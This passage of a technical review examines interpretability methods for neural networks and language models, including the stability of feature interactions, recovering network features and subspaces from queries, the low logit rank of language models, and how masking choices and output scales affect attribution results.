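where $I$ and $I'$ are the interaction's scaled weights in the two formats. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. For an interaction that keeps its sign, a value of 1.27 means that one weight is about 4.5 times the other.

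Scores were generally lower for larger models, for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and for prompts with worked examples. They were usually higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. These models scored higher in four comparisons with ordinary models that use a similar number of parameters per token, such as OLMoE-7B (1.71) against OLMo-1B (1.63). In each case, interactions among few words accounted for most of the difference.

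Qin and colleagues interpret the changes as hidden instability in the models, but the measurement method could also cause some of them. Small changes in the outputs cause large changes in the weights of big sets, and those weights were the least stable. The optimiser may also produce a different division into AND and OR terms when two divisions are almost equally sparse. Computing Fourier coefficients from the same outputs would help separate these explanations, because the coefficients require no such division and do not amplify noise.

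Either explanation limits what we can conclude from a short list of interactions. A model may have about 100 strong interactions in each format, but if most of them change when someone writes "ANSWER" in capitals, the list describes the model's response to one exact prompt.

### What happens to interactions during fine-tuning?

Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions while they fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were legal questions, general instructions, and Reddit comments labelled with emotions. At each point, they sorted the interactions into *removed* ones, which the model had at the start but had since lost; *preserved* ones, which it had kept throughout; and *new* ones.

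Most removals happened within the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions tended to involve many words, and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. Almost none of them appeared in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The preserved interactions involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by strength, appeared in the second model. Later in training, many new interactions among large sets of words emerged while the gap between training and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that this noise-removal stage is short.

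The length of training matters for this conclusion. The models trained for 30 passes through the data, in batches of 64. With about 58,000 Reddit comments, one pass takes roughly 1,000 steps, so most of the long period of overfitting consists of repeated passes over the same comments.

The sorting method also makes the preserved group look better. An interaction counts only if its strength exceeds a threshold, and it must do so at every check to stay "preserved". Small fluctuations will make weak interactions near the threshold drop out, and those that return count as new. We would therefore expect the preserved group to contain the strongest interactions even if fine-tuning only added random noise.

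Cancellation also depends on the size of the group. If $N$ effects of equal size have random signs, the absolute value of their sum averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$ of their total strength. That is 25% for ten effects and 10% for 70, so a large group appears to cancel more than a small one. The same applies to Lou and colleagues' comparison of shared and unshared interactions.

If the later interactions are real, sparsity can decrease as training continues. This casts doubt on the first condition of the sparsity proof, which Zhang and colleagues defend by arguing that well-trained networks rarely learn interactions among very many features. Whether a network meets this condition may depend on when training stopped.

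### Networks that compute parities

Some trained networks do not have low degree, such as the recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained to track parity. On strings of 50 bits, such a network has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, of degree 50, but about $10^{15}$ nonzero Möbius coefficients. Its function also violates the second condition of the sparsity proof, because its output alternates between +1 and −1 as the number of 1s increases.

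A recurrent network can learn such a function easily because it needs to store only one bit and update it after each symbol. Learning the function from random examples that give only the final answer is much harder. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on parities of $k$ unknown bits out of $n$. Standard training found the right bits, but the number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, and accuracy often stayed near chance for a long time before rising suddenly. Training can therefore produce parities of small sets, but not of large ones unless the architecture or the training data break the problem into steps.

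A language model can compute the parity of a string of bits in steps by writing out its reasoning. If it records the running result after each bit, each new result depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so each step has degree 2. The final answer still depends on the parity of the whole string. An experimenter would therefore see a low-degree function when holding the written steps fixed and reading the probability of the last one, but a parity of all the original bits when changing those bits and letting the model write new steps.

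All networks that compute a given parity perfectly have the same Fourier coefficients, regardless of their architecture or the strength of their initial bias towards simple functions. We therefore cannot infer from measurements on sentiment, trivia questions and next-word prediction how sparse a network will be on a task that requires combining many features. Goldreich-Levin would find the 50-bit parity, but ProxySPEX and SPEX with its usual settings would miss it.

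## What can be recovered when inputs are continuous?

The parity networks in the previous section take bits as input, but many networks take real numbers, like pixel intensities or sensor readings. A feature of such an input is often a weighted sum of its entries, such as the brightness of the left half of an image minus that of the right half. The weights form a vector $v$ that points in some *direction*, and the weighted sum $v^\top x$ measures how far the input $x$ extends in that direction. There are infinitely many directions, so we cannot list the candidates as we can with sets of bits.

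A *ridge function* has the form $f(x)=\sigma(v^\top x)$, where $v$ has length 1 and the *response* $\sigma$ is any function of a single number. It depends only on the component of $x$ along $v$, so moving $x$ at right angles to $v$ doesn't change the output.

A ridge function can still contain an interaction between the entries of $x$. On inputs of 0s and 1s, $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5-4)$ is the AND of five features. Its Fourier expansion has 32 nonzero coefficients, even though the function varies along only one direction of $x$.

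### Finding a neuron from its kink

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, each of which computes $\max(0,\,w^\top x+b)$ with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Its output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises at a steady rate on the other, so it has a kink at the boundary.

Suppose we can query $f(x)=\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2-5)$, and we know that it is a single ReLU unit but don't know its weights or constant. The outputs at $(3,0)$ and $(4,0)$ are 4 and 7, so the output rises by 3 when $x_1$ increases by 1. Extending this line back to zero puts the kink at $x_1=5/3$. The output at $(3,1)$ is 8, so the output rises by 4 when $x_2$ increases by 1. The weights are therefore 3 and 4, which gives the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the position of the kink makes the constant $-5$. However, $2\max(0,\,1.5x_1+2x_2-2.5)$ is the same function, so no query can show how a network divides a unit's scale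 between its input and output weights.

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the output along any straight path is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. At a kink, the *gradient* (the slope along each coordinate) jumps by the weights of the unit that switched, multiplied by its output weight. The other units contribute equally on both sides, so subtracting one gradient from the other isolates that unit, up to its sign. The sign is ambiguous because $\max(0,z)=z+\max(0,-z)$, so reversing a unit's weights changes the function only by a linear term, which has no kink.

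With more layers, the kinks are harder to interpret. A unit in the first layer switches along a flat boundary, but a second-layer unit's boundary can bend where it meets the boundary of a first-layer unit. For example, a second-layer unit that computes $\max(0,\,\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)-1)$ switches along the line $x_1+x_2=1$ where both inputs are positive, and along the line $x_1=1$ where $x_2$ is negative.

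Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, reviews the earlier query algorithms for ReLU networks, which rely on finding these kinks. Rolnick and Kording (2020) addressed deep networks, and two papers from 2021 gave algorithms for any network with one hidden layer and for three-layer networks. None of these methods works for smooth activation functions, because those have no kinks.

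### The subspace that a network depends on

A more modest goal is to find which input directions affect a network's output. Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020), in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, study networks of the form $M(x)=g(Ax)$, where the first layer multiplies the $n$ inputs by a matrix $A$ with $k<n$ rows. Changing $x$ in a direction perpendicular to every row of $A$ has no effect on the output, so the output depends only on the component of $x$ in the *span* of the rows, the $k$-dimensional subspace of all their weighted sums.

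Gradients reveal this subspace. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla M(x)=A^\top\,\nabla g(Ax),$$

which is a weighted sum of the rows of $A$, so every gradient lies in the span. To estimate a gradient, the experimenter queries a point and then takes a small step along each coordinate. Repeating this at random points produces more vectors in the span until no new directions appear.

This works only if the gradient varies. The function $x_1+x_2$ has gradient $(1,1)$ everywhere, so it gives only one direction. The function $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ has gradient $(1,0)$ in one quadrant and $(0,1)$ in another, and these two vectors span the plane.

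Jayaram and colleagues prove that for deep ReLU networks, $O(kn\log k)$ queries, which can all be chosen in advance, recover at least $k/2$ dimensions of the span with high probability. The theorem holds even if some later layers have only about $\log n$ units. It assumes that random inputs produce every on-off pattern of the first layer about equally often, that products of the later weights do not cancel exactly, and that the output is not almost always zero. Randomly initialised networks meet these conditions if their layers are wide enough.

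A second theorem applies to networks with differentiable activation functions when experimenters see only a yes-or-no answer to each query. Under further conditions on the gradients, they can recover the full span to high accuracy, but they have to choose later queries based on earlier answers.

In experiments, Jayaram and colleagues recovered the full span for reasonably wide networks, whether the weights were random or trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Recovery was incomplete only when layers were unrealistically thin. In one example, a network with 784 inputs had layers of 80, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. The span of its first layer has 80 dimensions, so the network ignores the other 704. The researchers added large amounts of random noise to MNIST images in the ignored dimensions. The resulting pictures looked like noise, but the networks still classified them as digits with high confidence.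 If the recovered span had been wrong, the noise would have changed the output.

The individual units cannot be determined from the span, because infinitely many sets of 80 vectors span the same subspace. If the first layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the span is usually the whole input space and gives no information about the units.

### More directions than dimensions

Interpretability researchers believe that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon they call *superposition*. For example, a layer with two activations might represent three features as three directions in a plane. Many researchers think superposition makes individual features harder to identify, because no choice of axes can give each feature its own axis.

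Liu studies this problem for functions that add up several ridge functions:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j(v_j^\top x).$$

The number of directions $n$ can exceed the number of dimensions $d$, and each direction has its own unknown response. A network with one hidden layer has this form, with one ridge function per unit.

Liu's main result is an algorithm that uses noisy queries to recover every direction whose response is sufficiently nonlinear. The experimenter chooses an accuracy $\varepsilon'$ and a range $R$. With high probability, every returned direction is within $\varepsilon'$ of a true one, up to sign. The algorithm finds every direction whose response differs from every straight line by at least $\varepsilon'$ somewhere between $-R$ and $R$. It also reconstructs $f$ to within $\varepsilon'$ for all inputs of length up to $R$. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial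 in the number of dimensions, the number of directions and the other parameters. There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do this from random examples alone, even for a single direction with an arbitrary response.

No algorithm can recover a network's features from queries if their responses are linear. The function $x_1+x_2$ could be a sum of two features, one along each axis, or a single feature along the diagonal. Both give the same output for every input, so queries cannot distinguish them.

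### Why each feature has its own frequencies

The Fourier transform expresses a function of real numbers as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector $y$, which points in the direction in which the wave varies and is longer for waves that oscillate faster. A ridge function varies only along $v$, so its frequency vectors all lie on the line through the origin in the direction of $v$. For a sum of $n$ ridge functions, they lie on $n$ such lines. Liu builds an algorithm on this observation, which comes from a 2016 proof about the limits of shallow networks.

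The lines meet only at the origin, so every other frequency on them belongs to exactly one feature, even if there are more lines than dimensions. Superposition therefore does not prevent recovery. A linear response does not oscillate, so its entire transform sits at the origin, where all the lines meet.

Other polynomials have the same problem. For example, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ equals the sum of squares along any other pair of perpendicular axes, so its directions are ambiguous even though its responses are nonlinear. Liu excludes such cases by assuming that every response is *Lipschitz*, meaning it is never steeper than some limit $L$, whereas a quadratic gets steeper without limit. A response that is quadratic within the range of interest and straight outside it satisfies this assumption, but the algorithm can find its direction only by querying inputs outside that range.

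A ridge function does not fade out at large distances, so the integral that defines its transform does not converge. Liu therefore multiplies $f$ by $e^{-\|x\|^2/(2\ell^2)}$, a bell-shaped weight that is close to 1 near the origin and close to zero well beyond distance $\ell$. The transform of a single ridge function then becomes

$$\widehat{\sigma^{(\ell)}}(v^\top y)\;\ell^{\,d-1}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\ell^2}{2}\,\big\|y-(v^\top y)v\big\|^2\Big),$$

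where $\widehat{\sigma^{(\ell)}}$ is the transform of the response after the same weighting in one dimension. The norm in the exponent is the distance from $y$ to the line along $v$. The transform is therefore tiny except within about $1/\ell$ of the line, so each line has become a thin tube.

The tubes overlap near the origin. If the sine of the angle between two directions is $\gamma$, their tubes separate at a distance of about $1/(\gamma\ell)$. Liu proves that a bounded Lipschitz response that is not nearly constant has enough weight at distances of at least about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which is much farther out than the separation distance when $\ell$ is large. The algorithm works with the slopes of $f$ to cover unbounded responses. It misses only linear responses, because their slopes are constant.

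### Searching for the tubes

Like the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, the search fixes the coordinates of a frequency vector one at a time and discards any group of vectors with too little total weight. It takes the coordinate values from a fine grid instead of using only 0 and 1.

The directions $(1,2,2)/3$ and $(2,1,-2)/3$ each define a line through the origin in three dimensions. If we fix only the first coordinate at 2, both lines are still possible, at the points $(2,4,4)$ and $(2,1,-2)$. If we fix the first two coordinates at $(2,4)$, only the first line is possible, and the third coordinate has to be 4. Dividing $(2,4,4)$ by its length of 6 gives the first direction. If we fix the first two coordinates at $(1,1)$, neither line contains a matching point, and the search stops there.

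The general algorithm starts by choosing random axes, so that the lines are likely to differ clearly from one another in the first two coordinates. It tries every grid value for those two coordinates, except near the origin, where the tubes overlap. At most one candidate then remains for each later coordinate, so the number of candidates stays polynomial however many dimensions there are.

Estimating the weight of a region again takes pairs of queries. For frequencies near a point $c$, the weight is proportional to

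$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\Big[e^{-\|\Delta\|^2/(4\ell^2)-i\,c^\top\Delta}\;f\big(x-\tfrac12\Delta\big)\,f\big(x+\tfrac12\Delta\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ and $\Delta$ are random and normally distributed. The two queried inputs differ only along the axes that the search has fixed or is currently testing. In the same way, a Goldreich-Levin pair has the same values for all the features that the search has not yet reached. The complex factor $e^{-i\,c^\top\Delta}$ replaces the parity signs. Once the algorithm has a direction, it estimates the transform at points along that line and inverts it to reconstruct the response.

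### How far this is from a trained network

Liu's theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The directions are separated. The sine of the angle between any two is at least $\gamma$, and the cost grows as $\gamma$ shrinks.
- Every response is Lipschitz.
- The network's output differs from a sum of ridge functions by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input, where $\varepsilon$ is smaller than one divided by a large polynomial in all the other parameters.
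- The experimenter knows the space in which the features are directions, and can query any point in it.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover any departure from this form by the network, as well as errors in reading the output. A network with two hidden layers usually departs from this form, because the bent boundary of the second-layer unit described above cannot occur in a finite sum of ridge functions, whose kinks run straight from end to end.

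The approximation also has to hold very far from normal inputs. To find directions to within 0.1 in ten dimensions, the settings in Liu's proof require $\ell$ to be over a million. The random inputs $x$ are then typically over two million units from the origin, even if we care only about inputs of length 10. The grid for the first two coordinates has more than $10^{37}$ points. A proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time does not need efficient settings. A practical version would surely use different settings, but that version would need its own justification.

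The fourth assumption matters most for language models. Researchers usually look for feature directions in a model's activations, and choosing those activations requires access to the model's internals. Query access is enough when the features are directions in the input itself, as they are for a network with one hidden layer.

Liu's paper is purely theoretical. It shows that superposition alone does not make features impossible to identify, but it does not show that any particular network's function is a sum of ridge functions.

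### What next-token logits reveal

Language models take discrete tokens, so an experimenter cannot vary their inputs continuously. But their outputs are vectors of real numbers, with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Although the vocabulary can have around 100,000 tokens, these vectors lie in a space with far fewer dimensions.

The reason is the last step of the computation, which multiplies a hidden vector of $d$ numbers summarising the prompt by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Suppose the hidden vector is $(a,b)$ and the four tokens in the vocabulary get the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. The first two logits then determine the other two for every prompt, so if we write the logits for many prompts as the rows of a matrix, at most two rows are linearly independent. The maximum number of linearly independent rows is the *rank* of the matrix, and it cannot exceed the hidden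 dimension $d$. Model outputs are often log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant for each prompt, but subtracting each row's mean removes the constant.

The measured rank is therefore a lower bound on the hidden dimension, and equals it if the model uses all its dimensions. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the hidden dimension and the final matrix of production models (cited in Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*). Queries determine this matrix only up to a change of coordinates, because applying any invertible linear map to the hidden vectors and undoing it in the matrix leaves all the logits unchanged. As with the span of a first layer, we learn a subspace but not which directions in it are meaningful.

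### From one token to whole continuations

Golowich and colleagues ask whether a similar limit applies to longer stretches of text. They build a matrix with a row for each *history* $h$, a piece of text that comes first. Each column stands for a *future* $f$, a piece of text that follows, paired with a possible next token $z$. The entry is the logit of $z$ after the model reads $h$ and then $f$. If this matrix has rank $r$, then $r$ numbers for each history are enough to determine how that history affects the model's predictions after any of the futures.

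The limit on next-token logits does not imply that this matrix has low rank. If the hidden dimension is 1, for example, the logits after any text are a single number times a fixed vector. That number can depend in any way on the combination of history and future, so the matrix can still have a very high rank. If its rank is low, that is a result of what the model has learned.

Low rank is a different kind of simplicity from sparsity. The table compares them for four functions of ten bits, with the first five bits as the history and the last five as the future.

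| Function | Nonzero Fourier coefficients | Nonzero Möbius coefficients | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all ten bits (±1) | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| AND of all ten bits (0 or 1) | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| OR of all ten bits (0 or 1) | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2 |
| Parity of the number of positions where history and future both have a 1 (±1) | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |

A parity function is the parity of the history's bits times the parity of the future's bits, so it has rank 1. A function with $s$ nonzero Fourier coefficients therefore has rank at most $s$. But a function can have very low rank and still be dense in the Fourier basis, or even in both bases, as AND and OR show. The last function is a bent function, and its rank of 32 is the highest possible for a matrix with 32 histories and 32 futures.

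### How low is the rank?

Golowich and colleagues studied five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two from the OLMo family, a Llama, a Gemma, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They took up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. They included only the 50 most likely tokens for each future to keep the matrix manageable.

They then computed the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the matrix. The best approximation of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ largest. In most cases, the $i$-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above one half (0.536 for OLMo-7b).

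The squared singular values are proportional to $i^{-2\alpha}$, so their sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if $\alpha$ is greater than one half. In that case, for any given accuracy, some fixed rank is enough however large the matrix is. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the rank has to grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an $\alpha$ of 0.374, so training must have produced the structure, which appeared early.

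An $\alpha$ of 0.536 is only just above one half, though. The error of the best approximation then falls roughly as $r^{-0.036}$, so halving it on a very large matrix would require about 200 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted $\alpha$ tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. Their smaller matrices gave nearly the same exponents, but we cannot be sure that $\alpha$ would stay above one half for all possible texts.

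There is better evidence that the patterns are meaningful. For each history, the researchers found the other history with the most similar row. The closest match for a text about an airstrip in Nigeria was a text about a former Canadian air base, and most other pairs were also related in meaning. Replacing the futures with randomly shuffled tokens left much of the space of patterns intact, and different trained models shared much more of that space than chance would explain.

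The researchers also tested whether the linear relationships between histories predict new text. They approximated the row for each of 50 new histories as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 others, fitting the weights on 10,000 futures. They then generated 15 tokens by applying the same weights to the other histories' logits. The predictions were closer to the full model's than those from an earlier training checkpoint or from the model given only the last five tokens. When they fitted the weights to next-token logits alone, the first token was good but the text soon got worse. A history's effect on later text is therefore approximately linear in a way that the final layer does not explain.

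### Learning a model from its logits

If the rank is exactly $r$, the model computes the same function as a simple recurrent network with a hidden state of $r$ numbers, whatever the model's actual architecture. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and the logits are a linear function of the state.

Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn any model of exact low rank in polynomial time if it can see the logits after any text it chooses. Sample texts alone are not enough. A model of rank 2 can generate random bits followed by a noisy copy of the parity of a hidden subset of those bits, so learning it efficiently from samples would solve the noisy parity problem.

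Real models have low rank only approximately. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the theorem to this case. The result also implies a weak form of Kushilevitz and Mansour's theorem about learning sparse functions, as we would expect from the bound on the rank of a sparse function.

The extension still requires a much better approximation than Golowich and colleagues measured. In the theorem, the average error of the best rank-$r$ approximation has to fall as $1/r^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. For OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and futures of up to 20 tokens, it fell roughly as $1/r^{0.1}$. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 would reduce the error by only about 37%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore does not cover OLMo2-1b, unless the error starts to fall much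 faster at higher ranks. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but consider their theoretical model a reasonable approximation of modern language models.

They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The learned model had rank 4,000 and produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". They show two samples but do not report how closely the learned model's probabilities match the original's.

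## How does the choice of masks change the result?

A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, so its value depends on which masks the experimenter includes and how often. The formula for $F(S)$ gives all $2^n$ masks equal weight, which is the same as keeping each feature with probability one half. For a text of 1,000 words, 99.8% of these masks keep between 450 and 550 words. For a text of 100 words, fewer than one mask in $10^{16}$ keeps at least 90. A surrogate could be wrong about all of these nearly complete texts without measurably reducing its faithfulness.

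### Keeping half the words or nine in ten

An experimenter can instead keep each feature with some other probability $p$. The parity functions then no longer average to zero, so we use the earlier replacement for product distributions, with its sign reversed:

$$\phi_i(m)=\frac{p-m_i}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

At $p=0.5$ this is the parity function of feature $i$. At $p=0.9$ it equals $-1/3$ when the mask keeps the feature and $3$ when the mask removes it. Each set of features has a coefficient, which is the average over all masks, weighted by their probability, of $f$ times the product of these functions for the features in the set.

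Take the "never fails" example again, where the logit is 0 with both words removed, −1 with either word alone and 2 with both. At $p=0.9$, the four masks have probabilities 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, and the coefficient on "never" is

$$0.09(-1)(-\tfrac13)+0.09(-1)(3)+0.81(2)(-\tfrac13)=-0.78 .$$

The table gives the results for three values of $p$.

| | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
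| Constant | −0.25 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Coefficient on each word | 0 | −0.5 | −0.78 |
| Coefficient on the pair | 0.75 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Share of variance an additive surrogate can reproduce | 0% | 33% | 90% |
| Average effect of adding "never" | 0 | +1 | +2.6 |

The function is the same in every column. At $p=0.9$, "fails" is usually present, so adding "never" nearly always raises the logit and the function looks almost additive. At $p=0.25$ it looks like a pure interaction, and at lower $p$, adding "never" lowers the logit on average.

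Hierarchy and sparsity also depend on the masks. At $p=0.25$, splitting on either word alone would not improve a greedy decision tree's fit, so a method like ProxySPEX could miss the pair in a long text. By contrast, a parity of five features has one nonzero coefficient at $p=0.5$ but 32 at $p=0.9$, including about 0.25 on each single feature. Masks that keep most features would therefore let a greedy tree find this parity, although the function is no longer sparse.

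*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of LIME that removes only a few pieces of text at a time, to stay close to the original text. LIME instead chooses the number to remove uniformly between one and all of them. The paper compares the two methods on a model that summarises news articles, using the same pieces of text and value function for both. Removing the pieces that the variant ranked highest changed the model's output more than removing those that LIME ranked highest. This test also removes only a small part of the text, so it favours a method fitted on similar masks.

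### What should replace a missing feature?

The experimenter must also choose what replaces a removed feature. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, blurs regions of an image and replaces words of a question with a padding token. A blurred region keeps its colours and rough shapes, so blurring removes only some of the information. For text, Qin and colleagues use a mask token, which they say avoids unnatural inputs.

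Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how natural such texts are to a language model. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify the reviews and one trained to follow instructions. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to replace.

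| Replacement | Unnatural to the fine-tuned model | Unnatural to the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Hiding the tokens from the model's attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| New words from a second language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

This contradicts the claim that mask tokens avoid unnatural inputs, at least for the instruction-tuned model. The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret because fine-tuning may have made it worse at detecting unnatural inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unusual style.

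They also tested whether the choice of replacement changes an experiment's conclusion. For each of several explanation methods, they counted how many of the tokens it picked out had to change before the model's answer flipped, then ranked the methods by that count. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar whichever replacement they used. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three second models agreed well with one another. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because all three had the same kind of training. The experiment compares explanation methods, so it does not measure how much an individual word's score would change.

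These results matter more for some SPEX experiments than for others. The sentiment classifier was fine-tuned for its task, and its original training included filling in mask tokens. The Llama model used for reading comprehension was a general instruction-tuned model.

But training on mask tokens does not necessarily make them neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tests LLaDA, a language model that generates text by filling in masks. Adding extra masks to the end of an input lowered performance by up to 23 percentage points for the base model and 27 for the instruction-tuned one. Adding dots instead lowered it by up to 3 and 10 points, respectively. In Dream, another model of this kind, masks and dots had similar effects.

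Replacing words with new ones from a second model keeps the text natural, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained their second models to push the classifier towards another label, so the test measures the effect of contradicting a word, not of removing it. Researchers can also swap in words from a matched prompt, such as a different year in a sentence about dates. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that such matches are easy to construct for artificial tasks but may not exist for general language. For example, reordering two sentences changes the tokens at many positions at once.

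### When masking pushes towards one answer

Replacing features can cause systematic errors in a network's answers, which more queries won't average out as they would random noise. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan while leaving the tumour visible changes the answer to "healthy".

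They measure this *missingness bias* as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and how often it does on complete ones. The divergence is zero when the frequencies match. If a model predicts "healthy" for half of the complete scans and 80% of the masked ones, the divergence is $0.8\ln1.6+0.2\ln0.4\approx0.19$.

Such a bias can create interactions that have nothing to do with the content of the features. Suppose that removing $r$ of $n$ patches raises the logit for "healthy" by $c\,r^2$, regardless of which patches they are. Since $r=\frac12\left(n+\sum_i\chi_{\{i\}}\right)$, expanding $c\,r^2$ gives a product of parity functions for every pair of patches, which adds $c/2$ to that pair's coefficient. With 16 patches, all 120 pairs would seem to interact.

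Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by applying a linear map to the model's logits, $z\mapsto Wz+b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the complete input. Because the bias depends on the fraction of features masked, they recommend a separate correction for each fraction. Across medical images, questions and tables, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs did. Changing the value that replaces masked features had inconsistent results.

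The reduction follows partly from the method itself, because the best-fitting $b$ makes the average predicted probabilities on the masked training inputs equal the class frequencies on the complete inputs. The brain scans provide better evidence. There, the features that LIME and SHAP selected after the correction did more to preserve the model's original confidence. However, these explanations describe the network together with the correction, so studying how the network itself responds to masked inputs requires the uncorrected outputs.

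### Words, sentences or patches

Dividing the input into larger units reduces the number of possible masks, but it can hide interactions. If we treat "never fails" as one unit, the logit is 0 without it and 2 with it. The unit has a coefficient of −1, and we can't detect the interaction between "never" and "fails".

We can calculate exactly how merging words into units changes the coefficients. A mask over units is a mask over words in which all the words of a unit share the same bit, so two words from the same unit cancel in a parity function. The coefficient on a set of units is the sum of the coefficients on all sets of words that contain an odd number of words from each of these units and an even number from every other unit. In the example, the unit's coefficient is $-0.5-0.5=-1$, and the pair's coefficient of 1 becomes part of the constant. We can therefore calculate sentence-level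 results from word-level results, but we can't recover word-level results from sentence-level ones.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first, then the phrases or words within only the few most important sentences. This saves queries, but it can miss a sentence whose words have strong effects that cancel when the whole sentence is removed. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, they found no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and ones that mix sentences with smaller units. The survey measured readers' preferences, so it is not evidence about which units better represent the model's behaviour.

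### Which output to measure

Two features can act separately on one scale and interact on another. Suppose each feature adds 2 to a logit that starts at 0.

| Features kept | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Joint effect beyond the separate effects | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

On the probability scale, the features seem redundant because a probability cannot rise above 1. An interaction in a probability is therefore not evidence that the network combines the features before it computes the logit.

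For generated text, both Kang and colleagues and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log-probability of the original answer $y$, which has $\ell$ tokens:

$$\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x_m).$$

This keeps the earlier words of the original answer fixed at every step. The score can fall because the model would now give a different answer or because it would word the same answer differently.

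Another option is to have the model write a new answer for each masked input and measure how similar that answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared log-probabilities with five such similarity measures on summarisation and question answering. Log-probabilities ranked the input's parts clearly differently from the similarity measures, some of which agreed closely with one another. The agreement also depended on the task and the model. For one pair of similarity measures, the rank correlation was 0.75 in summarisation and 0.83 in question answering.

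They recommend log-probabilities where available, because the resulting explanations did well on every measure used to test them. Among the alternatives that work without log-probabilities, BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words, gave the closest results. Survey participants judged the BERTScore explanations to be more faithful, but people cannot tell from a summary alone which words caused it.

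### When a provider returns only text

Sridhar and colleagues say that companies offering language models through an API often don't provide logits, and they leave a correction without logits to future work. Computing the average log-probability of the original answer requires the provider to score text that the user supplies. Probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated are not enough, because the model may give a different answer to a masked prompt. By contrast, Kang and colleagues' study of the trolley puzzle needed only the log-probabilities of "True" and "False".

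If a provider reports only the most likely tokens, the token being measured may be missing from the list. *PromptExp* (2024) sets the missing token's log-probability to 0. Taken literally, this treats a token that was too unlikely to be listed as certain, since a log-probability of 0 is a probability of 1. A better choice is the lowest log-probability on the list, which is an upper limit for the missing token, but this also distorts the result. If removing either of two features lowers the log-probability from near 0 to −6, and removing both lowers it to −12, a floor at −8 makes the second removal seem to lower it by only about 2. The two features then appear to interact.

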